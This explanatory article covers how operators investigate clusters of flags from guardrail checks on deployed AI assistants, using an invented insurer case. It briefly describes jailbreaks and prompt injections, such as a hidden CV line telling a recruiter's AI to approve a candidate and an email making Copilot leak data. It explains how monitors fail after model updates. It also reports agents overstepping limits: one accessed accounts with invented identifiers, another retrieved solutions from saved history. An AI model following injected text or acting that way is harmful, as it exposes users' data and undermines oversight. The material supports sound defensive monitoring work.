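# Finding the cause of clustered rule-check failures in a deployed AI system, and the role of adversarial inputs

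## What is a rule-check failure, and why do many occur together?

Companies that deploy an AI system for customers or staff usually write down what it must not do. A bank may forbid its assistant to give tax advice, and a software firm may forbid its coding agent to send passwords to outside servers. Nobody can read every conversation, so the operator adds a rule check, which automatically tests whether an input, reply or action breaks a written rule. The check is often a second AI model, and engineers also call such checks guardrails, safety classifiers or monitors. A flag is any failure the check reports, whether or not the check is right.

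Some flags are normal on any busy system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's checks for weapons-related requests on real traffic and measured a flag rate of 0.05%, or one case in 2,000. An investigation is needed when flags form a cluster, meaning a group that share features and are more numerous than chance and normal variation would produce. Users may have attacked the system, ordinary use may have changed, the system may have broken, or the check or the rule may be wrong. In the last case, the assistant may have behaved correctly. These causes need different repairs, since banning hostile users does not fix a faulty database query.

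In an invented example, an insurer's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day, and a check applies the rule "give no details of another person's policy" to its replies. The check normally raises 100 flags a day, but after a storm it raises 340. In the same week, the insurer's engineers update the tool the assistant uses to look up customers, and a message falsely claiming to come from staff is circulating. Any of these events could have caused the rise, as could something nobody has noticed yet.

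### Where checks sit and what forms they take

A check can examine the system's input or its output. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a design for keeping confidential material out of the prompts that programmers give to coding agents, intercepts each prompt before it reaches the main model. A second language model, in this case an open model from OpenAI, then compares the prompt with a policy file and returns a decision. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a check that tests each reply for policy violations, including disclosure of confidential information, before the user sees it. Such a check can stop a bad reply even after an attack has influenced the system.

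Agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software ("tools"), also need checks on their actions. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tests checks that run before each tool call. One looks at whether the call makes sense in context, for instance whether it contains a user ID, and another detects when the agent has skipped a tool it should have used.

A check on inputs can flag a request that the assistant would have refused anyway, while a check on replies flags only what the assistant said. The insurer's system checks replies, so if a hundred customers asked about their neighbours' policies and the assistant declined every time, the check would raise no flags.

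However, checking a reply without its input can give the wrong result. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could tell a model to swap the names of dangerous chemicals for innocent words, which made the reply look harmless to a classifier that was not given the question. They therefore built an "exchange classifier", which judges the reply together with the input. The insurer has a milder version of this problem, because "The policy runs until March" may be a breach of privacy or a good answer, depending on who asked and whose policy it is.

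The simplest form of check is a fixed pattern, such as a search for anything shaped like a policy number. It takes little compute and is predictable, but it would miss a reply that revealed a neighbour's cover in ordinary words. Most of the alternatives use a model, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two ways to do this. In the traditional way, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, and a classifier learns to tell them apart. The classifier is never given the policy itself, so changing the policy means retraining it. In the newer way, a language model receives the written policy along with the case and reasons about whether the case breaks the policy, so changing the check only requires editing the text. The newer way is slower and takes more compute, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples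 can still do better. In some domains the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content and the reasoning model to review it.

### What a flag can mean

Suppose a reviewer at the insurer opens a flagged conversation and finds that the assistant told a man how much his neighbour's policy would pay out. This is a real violation, meaning a case that breaks the rule and that the rule was meant to prevent. A case can be a real violation even if the check doesn't flag it. The check's sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags.

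The next conversation is with a woman who has two policies, one in her maiden name. The assistant gave her details of her older policy, and the check flagged this as disclosing someone else's policy. The reviewer has found a check error, which is a flag on a case that does not break the rule as written.

In another case, an executor with proof of his authority asked whether a dead man's house was still insured, and the assistant told him. The check applied the rule correctly, because the reply gave details of another person's policy, but no one who cares about customers' privacy would object to that reply. The fault is an overbroad rule, one whose wording forbids cases that its purpose does not. An engineer who mistakes this for a check error and "corrects" the check will train it to misapply the rule.

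How many flags of each sort should one expect? Let N be the number of conversations in a day, v the share of them that contain a real violation, s the sensitivity of the check, and f the share of all other conversations that it flags anyway (through check errors or an overbroad rule). Then

flags per day = N × [v × s + (1 − v) × f].

When violations are rare, the number of flags depends heavily on f. With N at 100,000 and no violations, an f of 0.1% produces the insurer's usual 100 flags, and an f of 0.34% produces 340. The rise after the storm could therefore have happened without the assistant revealing any customer's details. It could also mean that 240 more customers a day had their details exposed, or more than that if s is well below 1.

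Operators sometimes treat the flag rate as if it were the violation rate. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes a testing company that used voice recognition to find people who had sat an English test on behalf of visa applicants. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, and nobody seems to have asked whether that was a believable rate of cheating. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, yet reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. Hoffmann says this was probably because they deferred to the software. The British government cancelled visas based on their list.

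Another, less obvious cause of check errors is that a ready-made safety classifier follows the policy it learned in training, which may not be the policy of the company that deploys it (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026, *Regime-Conditional Verification*). For example, an insurer that buys a general "personal data" classifier is checking its system against someone else's definition of personal data.

### Five causes of a cluster

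An **adversarial input** is an input designed to make the system or its check fail. It is a jailbreak when a user designs it to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The US standards institute's catalogue of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) lists common techniques, such as asking the model to play a character without scruples, or writing the request in a code or a rare language that safety training did not cover. For example, a customer attempts a jailbreak by telling the assistant to act out a scene in which a claims manager reads a neighbour's file aloud.

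In a prompt injection, the adversarial instructions are in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. (NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" more broadly.) *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve the candidate for interview. This can work because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness.

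Most attackers want to avoid flags, but some aim to cause a burst of them. Hoffmann describes groups that mass-reported TikTok posts by minority creators, knowing that the platform's automatic moderation would sometimes remove a post after enough reports.

The cause may be **distribution shift**, meaning that the mix of inputs has changed since the operator calibrated the system or its check. After the storm, for example, people with a neighbour's tree on their roof will ask about the neighbour's insurance, with no ill intent.

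Shifts of this kind are routine. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared English prompts across time, user groups and places, using a collection of a million real queries sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. On their similarity score, where values near zero mean a large difference, prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and prompts from different places only 0.05. They also trained models on one set of prompts, tested them on another, and compared their answers with those of models trained on data that matched the test. The mismatched models lost 73% of these head-to-head comparisons on average, which is a measure of how often their answers were worse, not how much worse they were. Another AI model judged the answers on quality, so the experiment doesn't show how often a shift leads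 to broken rules.

**A change or fault in the system** can cause many failures at once. For example, an updated lookup tool might match customers by surname and postcode and return the record of a customer's brother. The system can also change without any action by the operator, because many assistants run on a model that another company hosts and revises. Bajaj (2026) reports in *Evaluation Blindness* that in spring 2023, developers using GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface found that it followed instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. According to Bajaj, their forum posts brought the change to light about a week later.

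**A change or fault in the check** can cause many reported failures at once. In the simplest case, someone lowers the score at which the check reports a failure, or installs a new version. The rise in flags may be good news if the new version finds violations that the old one missed.

Less obviously, a check can go wrong while staying exactly as it was. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are small classifiers that take the internal states of the main model as their input. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the main model with an updated version and left the probe and the threshold alone. In 10 of 18 comparisons the share of harmless prompts above the threshold at least doubled, and in the worst it went from 1.01% to 15.12%. (In one it fell by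 half or more, which would have made the check too lenient.)

The usual measure of a classifier's quality gave no warning. That measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it never moved by more than 0.0058. The reason is that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update pushes every score up by the same amount, the order survives while many harmless prompts cross the fixed threshold. For bell-shaped scores with an unchanged spread, a push of about 1.3 standard deviations is enough to turn 1% into 15%. (In the experiments the spread changed too, and Shire and Kim needed both quantities to account for the results.)

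A fault can also lie in the software around the check. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) examines checks that use a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it gives a score. If the operator sets the limit on the model's text too low, the model reaches the limit before giving a score, and the surrounding software records a default value. With OpenAI's o3, half of the harmless prompts received a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens (word fragments), while adversarial prompts needed a limit of 117 to reach the same proportion. The default value the programmer chose determines whether this fault produces many flags at once or a suspicious absence of them.

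**The rule may be badly drawn.** OpenAI says that it often launches a model under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns the risks in real use, so some overbreadth at the start is deliberate. Overbreadth is also hard to avoid. Hoffmann notes that a safeguard against writing phishing emails will probably block other emails too, because the model lacks the context to tell what the writer intends. But a rule that nobody has edited will produce more flags only if more cases fall under its wording. For example, a storm could lead many adult children to contact the insurer on behalf of elderly parents.

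### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift covers several different changes, and statisticians separate them with a little notation. Write X for what the check examines, here a whole conversation, and Y for the correct verdict on it, violation or not. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that predicts what students know, starts from the fact that the joint probability of X and Y splits in two ways, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y), and names each shift after the part that moves:

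- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs. P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. For the insurer it would be a flood of storm claims, each as innocent or as guilty as it would have been in June.
- Label shift is a change in the mix of cases. P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Violations become more common, but a typical violation looks just as it did before.
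- Concept shift is a change in what counts as correct. P(Y|X) changes. If the insurer's lawyers decide that married couples may hear about each other's policies, a reply that was a violation on Monday is fine on Tuesday, word for word.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same three categories. Real cases don't separate as neatly. For example, if the storm brings in riskier conversations, P(X) changes, and the overall share of violations normally changes too.

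A change in the inputs alone can greatly change the number of flags. Suppose, using figures separate from the insurer's, that 2% of conversations are of a delicate type, and that the check flags 3% of those and 0.02% of the rest. Per 100,000 conversations, that gives 60 flags from the delicate type and about 20 from the rest, or about 80 in all. If the delicate type grows to 10% of conversations, the flags become 300 and 18, or 318 in all. The total has roughly quadrupled, although the system and the check treat each type of conversation exactly as before.

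### Designed and undesigned change

An attack is also a distribution shift, because when a jailbreak spreads, conversations of a new kind arrive and P(X) changes. The two explanations are therefore not mutually exclusive. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) call adversarial change "a special kind of concept drift" for classifiers in general, using "concept drift" for any change in the data, including changes in what counts as correct. They distinguish it from other drift in three ways. It affects only the malicious cases, it depends on the particular classifier in use because attackers first probe that classifier to learn how it behaves, and it is always intended to make that classifier fail.

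It is useful to distinguish designed from undesigned changes in inputs because they differ in what happens after a repair. Attackers rephrase their questions in response to an insurer adjusting its check, but storm victims do not. This is why Microsoft's advice on responding to AI incidents treats lists of blocked inputs as a stopgap. Telling the two kinds of change apart from data is harder and requires evidence beyond the fact that the inputs changed.

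The distinction is not always clear. Sethi and Kantardzic were describing attackers who evade a classifier, which does not fit the people who set out to trigger TikTok's moderation. The sender of a designed text is also not always hostile. A worried customer might paste the fake staff message into the chat to ask whether it is genuine. If the message's author wrote it to deceive customers and was not thinking of the assistant, it was not an adversarial input, although it could still set off the check.

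More than one of the five causes can be present at once. Hoffmann reviewed more than 200 recorded incidents and found that several mechanisms of harm can be active simultaneously, and Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect. Shire and Kim's experiments combine two causes, a change in the main model and a check that fails because of it. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), which deals with systems that keep learning from incoming data, points out that an attacker can inject malicious cases while a genuine change is under way. At the insurer, an attacker might choose the week of the storm.

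Two causes can also combine to produce extra flags that neither would have produced alone. Perhaps the updated lookup tool mixes up customers only when they live in the same building, which hardly mattered until the storm damaged whole blocks of flats and everyone in them got in touch at once. Or perhaps the tool works, and the flags come from relatives whom the rule should never have covered, with a few successful impostors among them. The investigator can't tell from the total of 340 which explanation is right, or even whether it still includes the usual hundred flags, and so has to begin by sorting the flags into groups.

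## When do many failures count as one cluster?

To call the insurer's 340 flags a cluster, an investigator has to judge both that 340 is more than normal variation would produce and that the flags belong together. Either can be true without the other. For example, a storm might cause a hundred unrelated problems on the same day, and six accounts could repeat one trick every day without changing the total much.

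### Is the count unusually high?

If flags arrive independently at a steady average rate, the number per day follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With 100 flags expected per day, the standard deviation is the square root of 100, or 10. The insurer would therefore see between 90 and 110 flags on about two days out of three if only chance caused the variation.

In the invented example, the insurer's past records show a day-to-day standard deviation of 20. Real counts usually vary more than the Poisson distribution allows, because the events behind them are connected. For example, a customer who gets a puzzling answer may ask again four times, and one mistake becomes five flags. Statisticians describe the extra variation with a factor φ (phi), where variance = φ × mean. For the insurer φ is 400/100, or 4, and the distance from normal is

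(340 − 100) / 20 = 12 standard deviations.

Using the Poisson standard deviation of 10 instead of the insurer's own 20 would have put the count 24 standard deviations above normal, and either result is too high for an ordinary bad day. The choice matters more for smaller rises. A day with 135 flags is 3.5 standard deviations above normal by the Poisson figure, which looks like an emergency, but only 1.75 by the insurer's own figure, and a day that high happens about once a month.

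Public health agencies face the same problem when they decide whether a count of disease reports deserves an investigation. Their simplest method raises an alarm when a day's count reaches three standard deviations above the mean, both calculated from the previous seven days. In theory, this gives a false alarm about once in two years of daily testing, but seven days give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, calculate that the actual false alarm rate is 1.55%, or about once every two months. The rate rose to 9.53% when the baseline counts were all ones and twos. Many rules will have similarly low baseline counts, since a rule may attract only a flag or two on a normal day.

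A longer baseline helps if it accounts for trends and the day of the week. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK Health Security Agency did this for Covid cases in 316 areas of England. The model compared each of the latest 14 days with a forecast based on the 42 days before that period, which kept a current outbreak out of its own baseline. It estimated a separate level for each day of the week and used the same φ to account for extra variation.

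They also had trouble with the denominator. At first the model adjusted for the number of people tested. When schools began mass testing in March 2021, the number of tests rose sharply and then fell, and the fall made the share of positive results look high. The system then rated more areas red, so the agency went back to plain case numbers. The insurer has a similar choice between counting flags and measuring flags per conversation. If conversations double, flags should roughly double too, which is a reason to watch the rate. But if the extra conversations are all "When will the engineer come?", the rate halves while just as many customers have their details exposed. It is safer to watch both the count and the rate.

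Testing one day at a time also misses slow rises, as *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) points out. A cumulative sum can catch them. Each day the operator takes yesterday's sum, adds today's distance from normal in standard deviations, subtracts a small allowance, and resets the sum to zero if it is negative. If the insurer had 130 flags every day, each day would be only 1.5 standard deviations above normal. With an allowance of 0.5, the sum would grow by 1 a day, and an alarm set at 5 would go off on the fifth day.

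### Searching many subgroups

Operators rarely test only the total number of failures, because a serious problem in one language or software version can be too small a share of the total to notice. Testing every combination of ten rules, ten languages and five versions means 500 tests a day. If each test has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, the operator should expect 500 × 0.01 = 5 false clusters a day. If the tests are independent, fewer than one day in a hundred will have none. A false cluster can look convincing because it is easy to think of a reason why, for example, Portuguese speakers on the newest version might be having trouble.

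Small subgroups cause many of the false alarms. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* gives false-alarm figures for 959 diseases. The rarest diseases had very low false-alarm rates but produced more false alarms than any other group, because there were so many rare diseases.

One response is to make every test stricter. Dividing the 1% by 500 keeps the chance of any false alarm that day to about 1%, but it raises the threshold for each subgroup from 2.3 standard deviations to 4.1. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that this also suppresses genuine anomalies. The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is roughly the share of alarms that are false. The operator usually does this by ranking the 500 results by p-value (the chance of a count at least that high if nothing is wrong), smallest first. To hold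 the rate to 10%, the operator finds the last result whose p-value is no more than 10% times its rank divided by 500, then keeps that result and every one before it. If ten subgroups have p-values below 0.002, all ten stay on the list, and about one of them is probably false. Checking them against the next day's data will usually reveal which one.

The total of 340 would remain significant after any reasonable correction. But a test can mislead when someone reads through the flags, notices a pattern and tests only that pattern. They have in effect searched through every pattern they might have noticed, and nobody has counted how many there were.

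### Sorting by what the system recorded

The easiest way to group flags is by fields the system already stores: rule, time, software version, account and language. Investigators then need to compare each group with ordinary traffic. If 80% of the flags come from conversations in German, that means little when 80% of all conversations are in German.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, define two measures for groups of model errors that work equally well for flags. With flags in place of errors, they are

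- coverage = flags in the group / all flags
- error ratio = flags in the group / unflagged conversations in the group.

The group "conversations in English" may cover nearly every flag and still explain nothing, because its error ratio is no higher than that of other groups. A group with a high error ratio that covers very few flags is real but accounts for little of the rise.

Searching for fixed wording takes only a little more work. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a system for analysing the logs of AI agents, uses text patterns to find details such as tool names and error messages. A search for one sentence of the fake staff message would find every conversation where someone pasted it, including those that raised no flag. It would miss reworded versions and be little use for finding worried relatives, who all phrase their questions differently.

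### Sorting by meaning

Investigators use embeddings to group texts that share a meaning but not their wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups texts whose embeddings are close together. In the common k-means method, the investigator chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts' embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A language model then reads a sample from each group and writes a description of it.

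Anthropic published a system of this kind, Clio, in December 2024 (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A model first summarises each conversation by attributes such as its topic. Clio then embeds the summaries, groups them with k-means, has a model title each group, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, it put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations, as many as the insurer receives in a day, cost about $49.

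Clio revealed attacks that could not be seen in single conversations. In one case, many accounts were requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual request broke the rules, but Anthropic's staff investigated, found coordinated abuse and removed the accounts. In another, many accounts were using an identical, elaborate prompt to produce sexual role-play. The same method also showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged groups of conversations about CVs, programming questions close to computer security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A group of similar flagged conversations is therefore not evidence of an attack by itself.

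The 94% measures how well Clio recovers topics in artificial chats, each of which has a clear topic. Real conversations may fit several groups or none, and Tamkin and colleagues treat the results as leads to investigate. They also say that Clio can't find a single extreme case, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. To protect privacy, Clio normally discards groups that involve only a few accounts. Anthropic switches off this filter for safety investigations, and an insurer looking for six accounts would have to do the same.

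Topic is also often the wrong thing to group by. Two customers may ask almost the same question about storm damage, and one gets a stranger's record because of a faulty lookup while the other triggers a check error. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for finding weaknesses in language models, therefore embeds each question together with a description of what went wrong in the answer. Its clustering algorithm may leave outliers unassigned, and for the five models with published figures, 32% to 51% of failures ended up in no group. A model describes each group from a few typical failures, plus some borderline ones paired with the most similar cases that did not fail. Without those non-failing cases, the description tends to be too broad. For the insurer, these cases would be unflagged conversations that closely resemble flagged ones.

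### Are the groups real?

K-means always returns the number of groups the investigator asked for, even if the data have none. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026), a study of how agreement develops in conversations, guards against this by generating 200 artificial datasets with the same average and spread as the real one but no subgroups. It clusters those too and compares their silhouette scores with the real dataset's. The silhouette score measures how much closer items are to their own group than to the next nearest one. *FailureScope* (2026), which groups test tasks partly by which models fail them, instead shuffles each model's results across tasks 1,000 times. This keeps every model's pass rate but removes any tendency for models to fail the same tasks. The real groups scored well above those from the shuffled data.

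Both tests check for any structure at all, but someone investigating a sudden rise needs to know what differs from a normal week. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares two sets of agent actions and highlights the kinds that are more common in one. In one of the paper's tests, only 79 of a coding agent's 4,006 actions involved the project's saved history, from which it could retrieve the solutions, yet those 79 formed a visible clump. Across three tests, a reviewer following the tool's suggested order would have reached the first confirmed misbehaviour within about four actions on average, compared with between 6 and 91 in random order. The highlighting is only a guide to where to look, and Zhong and colleagues say it is not a statistical test. The insurer could use the tool to compare this week's flags with last month's.

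Language models can also sort failures without embeddings. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had a model identify the first major mistake in each of about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models, then build categories from the resulting labels. The 17 categories covered 95.2% of the errors. Another model judged the assignments 92% accurate, but this was an easy test because the model only had to choose between the assigned category and a random alternative.

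A harder test is to hide known patterns in the data and see whether a method recovers them. Stringham and colleagues did this with maths and health questions, scoring each recovered description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). An earlier method based on embeddings never averaged above 3.25. Giving a model all the failures and asking what they had in common scored between 2.86 and 4.47, depending on whose errors it was reading. This second approach is good enough to suggest where to look, but not to replace reading the conversations. With only 340 flags, an insurer can try several methods.

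### Labelling by people

Someone therefore has to read a sample from each group and decide whether each flag is a real violation, a check error or the product of an overbroad rule. A model can help only after people have checked its labels. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applied Clio to 250,000 conversations. Researchers hand-labelled ten conversations for each attribute they wanted to study, and the model's labels initially matched theirs only 56% of the time.

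Estimates from small samples are imprecise. If reviewers read 30 flags from a group of 150 and find 18 real violations, they would estimate a rate of 60% for the whole group, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 76%. Reading all 340 flags takes a few days, which is worthwhile when the team will use the results to decide what to repair.

### Concentration without an attacker

Language models concentrate their errors even when no one is attacking them, so a narrow concentration of failures can suggest an attack but doesn't prove one. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) found that three simple text patterns caught 51.7% of one small model's errors in a specialised programming language. A single pattern, for three operations that don't exist in the language, matched 35%.

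Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, provide an example closer to the insurer's. They ran AI agents through 2,970 simulated customer-service episodes for an airline and a shop, with another model playing the customers. A script looked for three kinds of violation: acting before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without explicit consent, and using made-up data such as an invented user or order number. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in the retail tasks, invented identifiers made up over 93% of the failures, and the other two kinds did not occur at all. (The paper's table presents the exact figure, 93.7%, as a share of all episodes instead. The concentration is just as extreme on that reading.)

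In one episode, a simulated customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal information. The agent looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345, the shop's system accepted it, and the agent got into an account without the customer identifying himself. The simulated customers had ordinary errands, and nobody had designed their messages to cause this. An investigator who saw only the flags would have found hundreds of nearly identical breaches of account security, the same pattern a successful attack would produce.

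### The 340 flags

At the insurer, sorting by account brings up six accounts with far more flags than any others, and all of those flags come from conversations containing the fake staff message. Grouping the rest by meaning brings out relatives who ask about a family member's claim. The remaining flags have no evident connection. Reviewers then read all 340 conversations, with these invented results:

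| Group | Flags | Real violations | Check errors | Overbroad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Relatives asking about a claim | 150 | 90 | 0 | 60 |
| Fake staff message | 90 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 340 | 190 | 90 | 60 |

The scattered flags match the insurer's usual hundred a day, and four in five of them are check errors. If a normal day has the same mix, real violations rose by 170 a day during the storm week, while flags rose by 240. Either of the other two groups would have raised an alarm on its own. Added to the usual hundred, the flags linked to the staff message would have put the count 4.5 standard deviations above normal, and those linked to the relatives would have put it 7.5 above.

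The 150 flagged replies to relatives do not all have the same fault. In 90 cases, the assistant gave details to someone with no right to them. In the other 60, the relative had authority on record to deal with the claim, and the reply broke the rule only because the rule's wording made no exception for this. The description "relatives asking about a claim" fits both groups, so only the reviewers' labels separate the privacy breaches from the proper replies.

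The fake staff message appeared in 120 conversations that day, all on the six accounts. Of these conversations, 90 (75%) raised a flag, compared with 0.25% of all others. The group's coverage is only 26%, but its error ratio is 90/30, or 3, compared with about 0.003 for the whole day's traffic. The 90 flags are also far from independent, since at most six account holders, and perhaps only one person, produced them.

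## How do investigators find what caused a cluster?

The insurer now knows which flags belong together, but a shared feature doesn't establish the cause. The relatives may have received other people's details because of the new lookup tool, what the storm led them to ask, or both. Investigators find out by recreating the situation and changing parts of it, so they need a good record of the original.

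### Saving the evidence

Investigators first copy all the evidence, before anyone repairs anything. An engineer who reinstalls the old lookup tool may stop the failures but may also delete the version that caused them. Other evidence disappears even if no one attempts a repair, because logs expire, staff correct customer records, and a company that hosts a model may withdraw an old version.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe three kinds of cause that an investigator may have to test, and use them to decide what information to keep. System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that passes text between the model, its tools and the user. Contextual factors are specific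 to the case, such as the task, the available tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled what it was given, and may occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. Ezell and colleagues use the term to classify errors and don't assume that an agent thinks as people do.

One incident can involve contextual factors, system factors and cognitive errors. In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. In Ezell and colleagues' analysis, the email was a contextual factor and the scaffolding's failure to filter it was a system factor. The cognitive error may have been a failure to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or the model may have identified the commands and complied anyway.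 Outsiders can't tell which, because the public advisories omit the logs and the model's written reasoning.

For the insurer, the list of things to save might look like this:

| Record | What investigators can test with it |
|---|---|
| Whole conversations, with the system prompt and times | Whether the same input fails again |
| Each call to the lookup tool and the record it returned | Whether the assistant received the wrong record or misused the right one |
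| Versions and settings of the model, tool and scaffolding | Whether an update made the difference |
| A copy of the customer database from that day | Whether the old tool would have made the same mistake on the same data |
| The rule's wording, and the check's version, threshold and scores | Whether the check or the rule changed |
| A log of all changes, and who approved them | What happened shortly before the rise |

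Ezell and colleagues focus on incidents that cause harm. Someone investigating flags also has to consider that the flags may be wrong, so the table includes the rule and the check. The insurer should also save scores for unflagged conversations, because the flagged ones alone would not show a general upward drift in scores. The log of approvals is included because Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, want investigators to have the organisation's own records as well as the technical ones.

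Complete logs cost money to store and are full of personal data. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping them for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation begins. They give the example of Anthropic, which kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company stores nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

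In the European Union, the law can affect the order of these steps. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, and an assistant that answers questions about policies would probably not count as high-risk. The insurer still has a practical reason to be careful, because once engineers alter the system, they can no longer use it to see how it failed.

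Investigators can save evidence without delaying an emergency response. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that agents it was testing had acted against real people on the internet, it stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to its *Incident Report*. Isolating a machine stops the harm and preserves the data on the machine. The insurer could similarly switch off the new lookup tool for customers while keeping a working copy for tests.

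### Building a timeline

Next, investigators list everything that changed before and during the rise. Finding the cause is harder when several things changed, and two investigations by Anthropic show why. Both were about the quality of its models' answers rather than rule checks, but they involved the same problem of tracing many complaints to their causes.

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published that September, the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its engineers eventually found three bugs:

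- From August 5, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- From August 25, a faulty configuration made some servers occasionally produce very unlikely text, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer.
- A change to the code that picks the next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The system would sometimes lose the most probable word altogether.

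On August 29, Anthropic engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, two days later, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to a change that seemed ordinary. A timeline limited to changes that people consider risky would have left this one out.

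The overlap also made each correct explanation look wrong. An engineer who suspected the routing error would have found complaints about models and platforms that the error had barely affected, and might have rejected the explanation. Anthropic's engineers saw different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which together looked like random deterioration.

The routing error also matters to anyone looking for an attacker. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated failures while others had none. An investigator who sorted the failures by account would have found a small group of users with far more failures than everyone else, much as the insurer found its six accounts.

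The second investigation followed six weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* gives the dates of three faults. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, and it reversed the change on April 7. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour, and it fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16, it told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words or less, and it withdrew the limit on April 20. A user who complained on April 1 could therefore have been affected by the first two faults at once, and one who complained on April 17 by only the third.

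Knowing which users are unaffected can help investigators locate a fault. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company confirmed early on that its models were working normally for customers who used them directly through its programming interface, so the fault had to lie in something that Claude Code and two related products added around the model. The insurer could make the same comparison if, say, its telephone staff used the new lookup tool without the assistant. If they also received the wrong records, the language model would be unlikely to be the cause.

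Some entries come from people rather than automatic alarms. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents. The insurer should therefore check when the first customer complained, which may have been before the first day with too many flags.

Investigators can use a timeline to identify possible causes. At the insurer, a storm, a tool update and a fake staff message all occurred within a week, so investigators cannot separate their effects using dates alone.

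### Replaying saved cases

To separate them, investigators rerun saved conversations through the system, usually with one thing changed, so they first need access to those conversations. At Anthropic, privacy controls limited when and how engineers could look at users' exchanges with Claude, especially those not submitted as feedback. The controls protected users but kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

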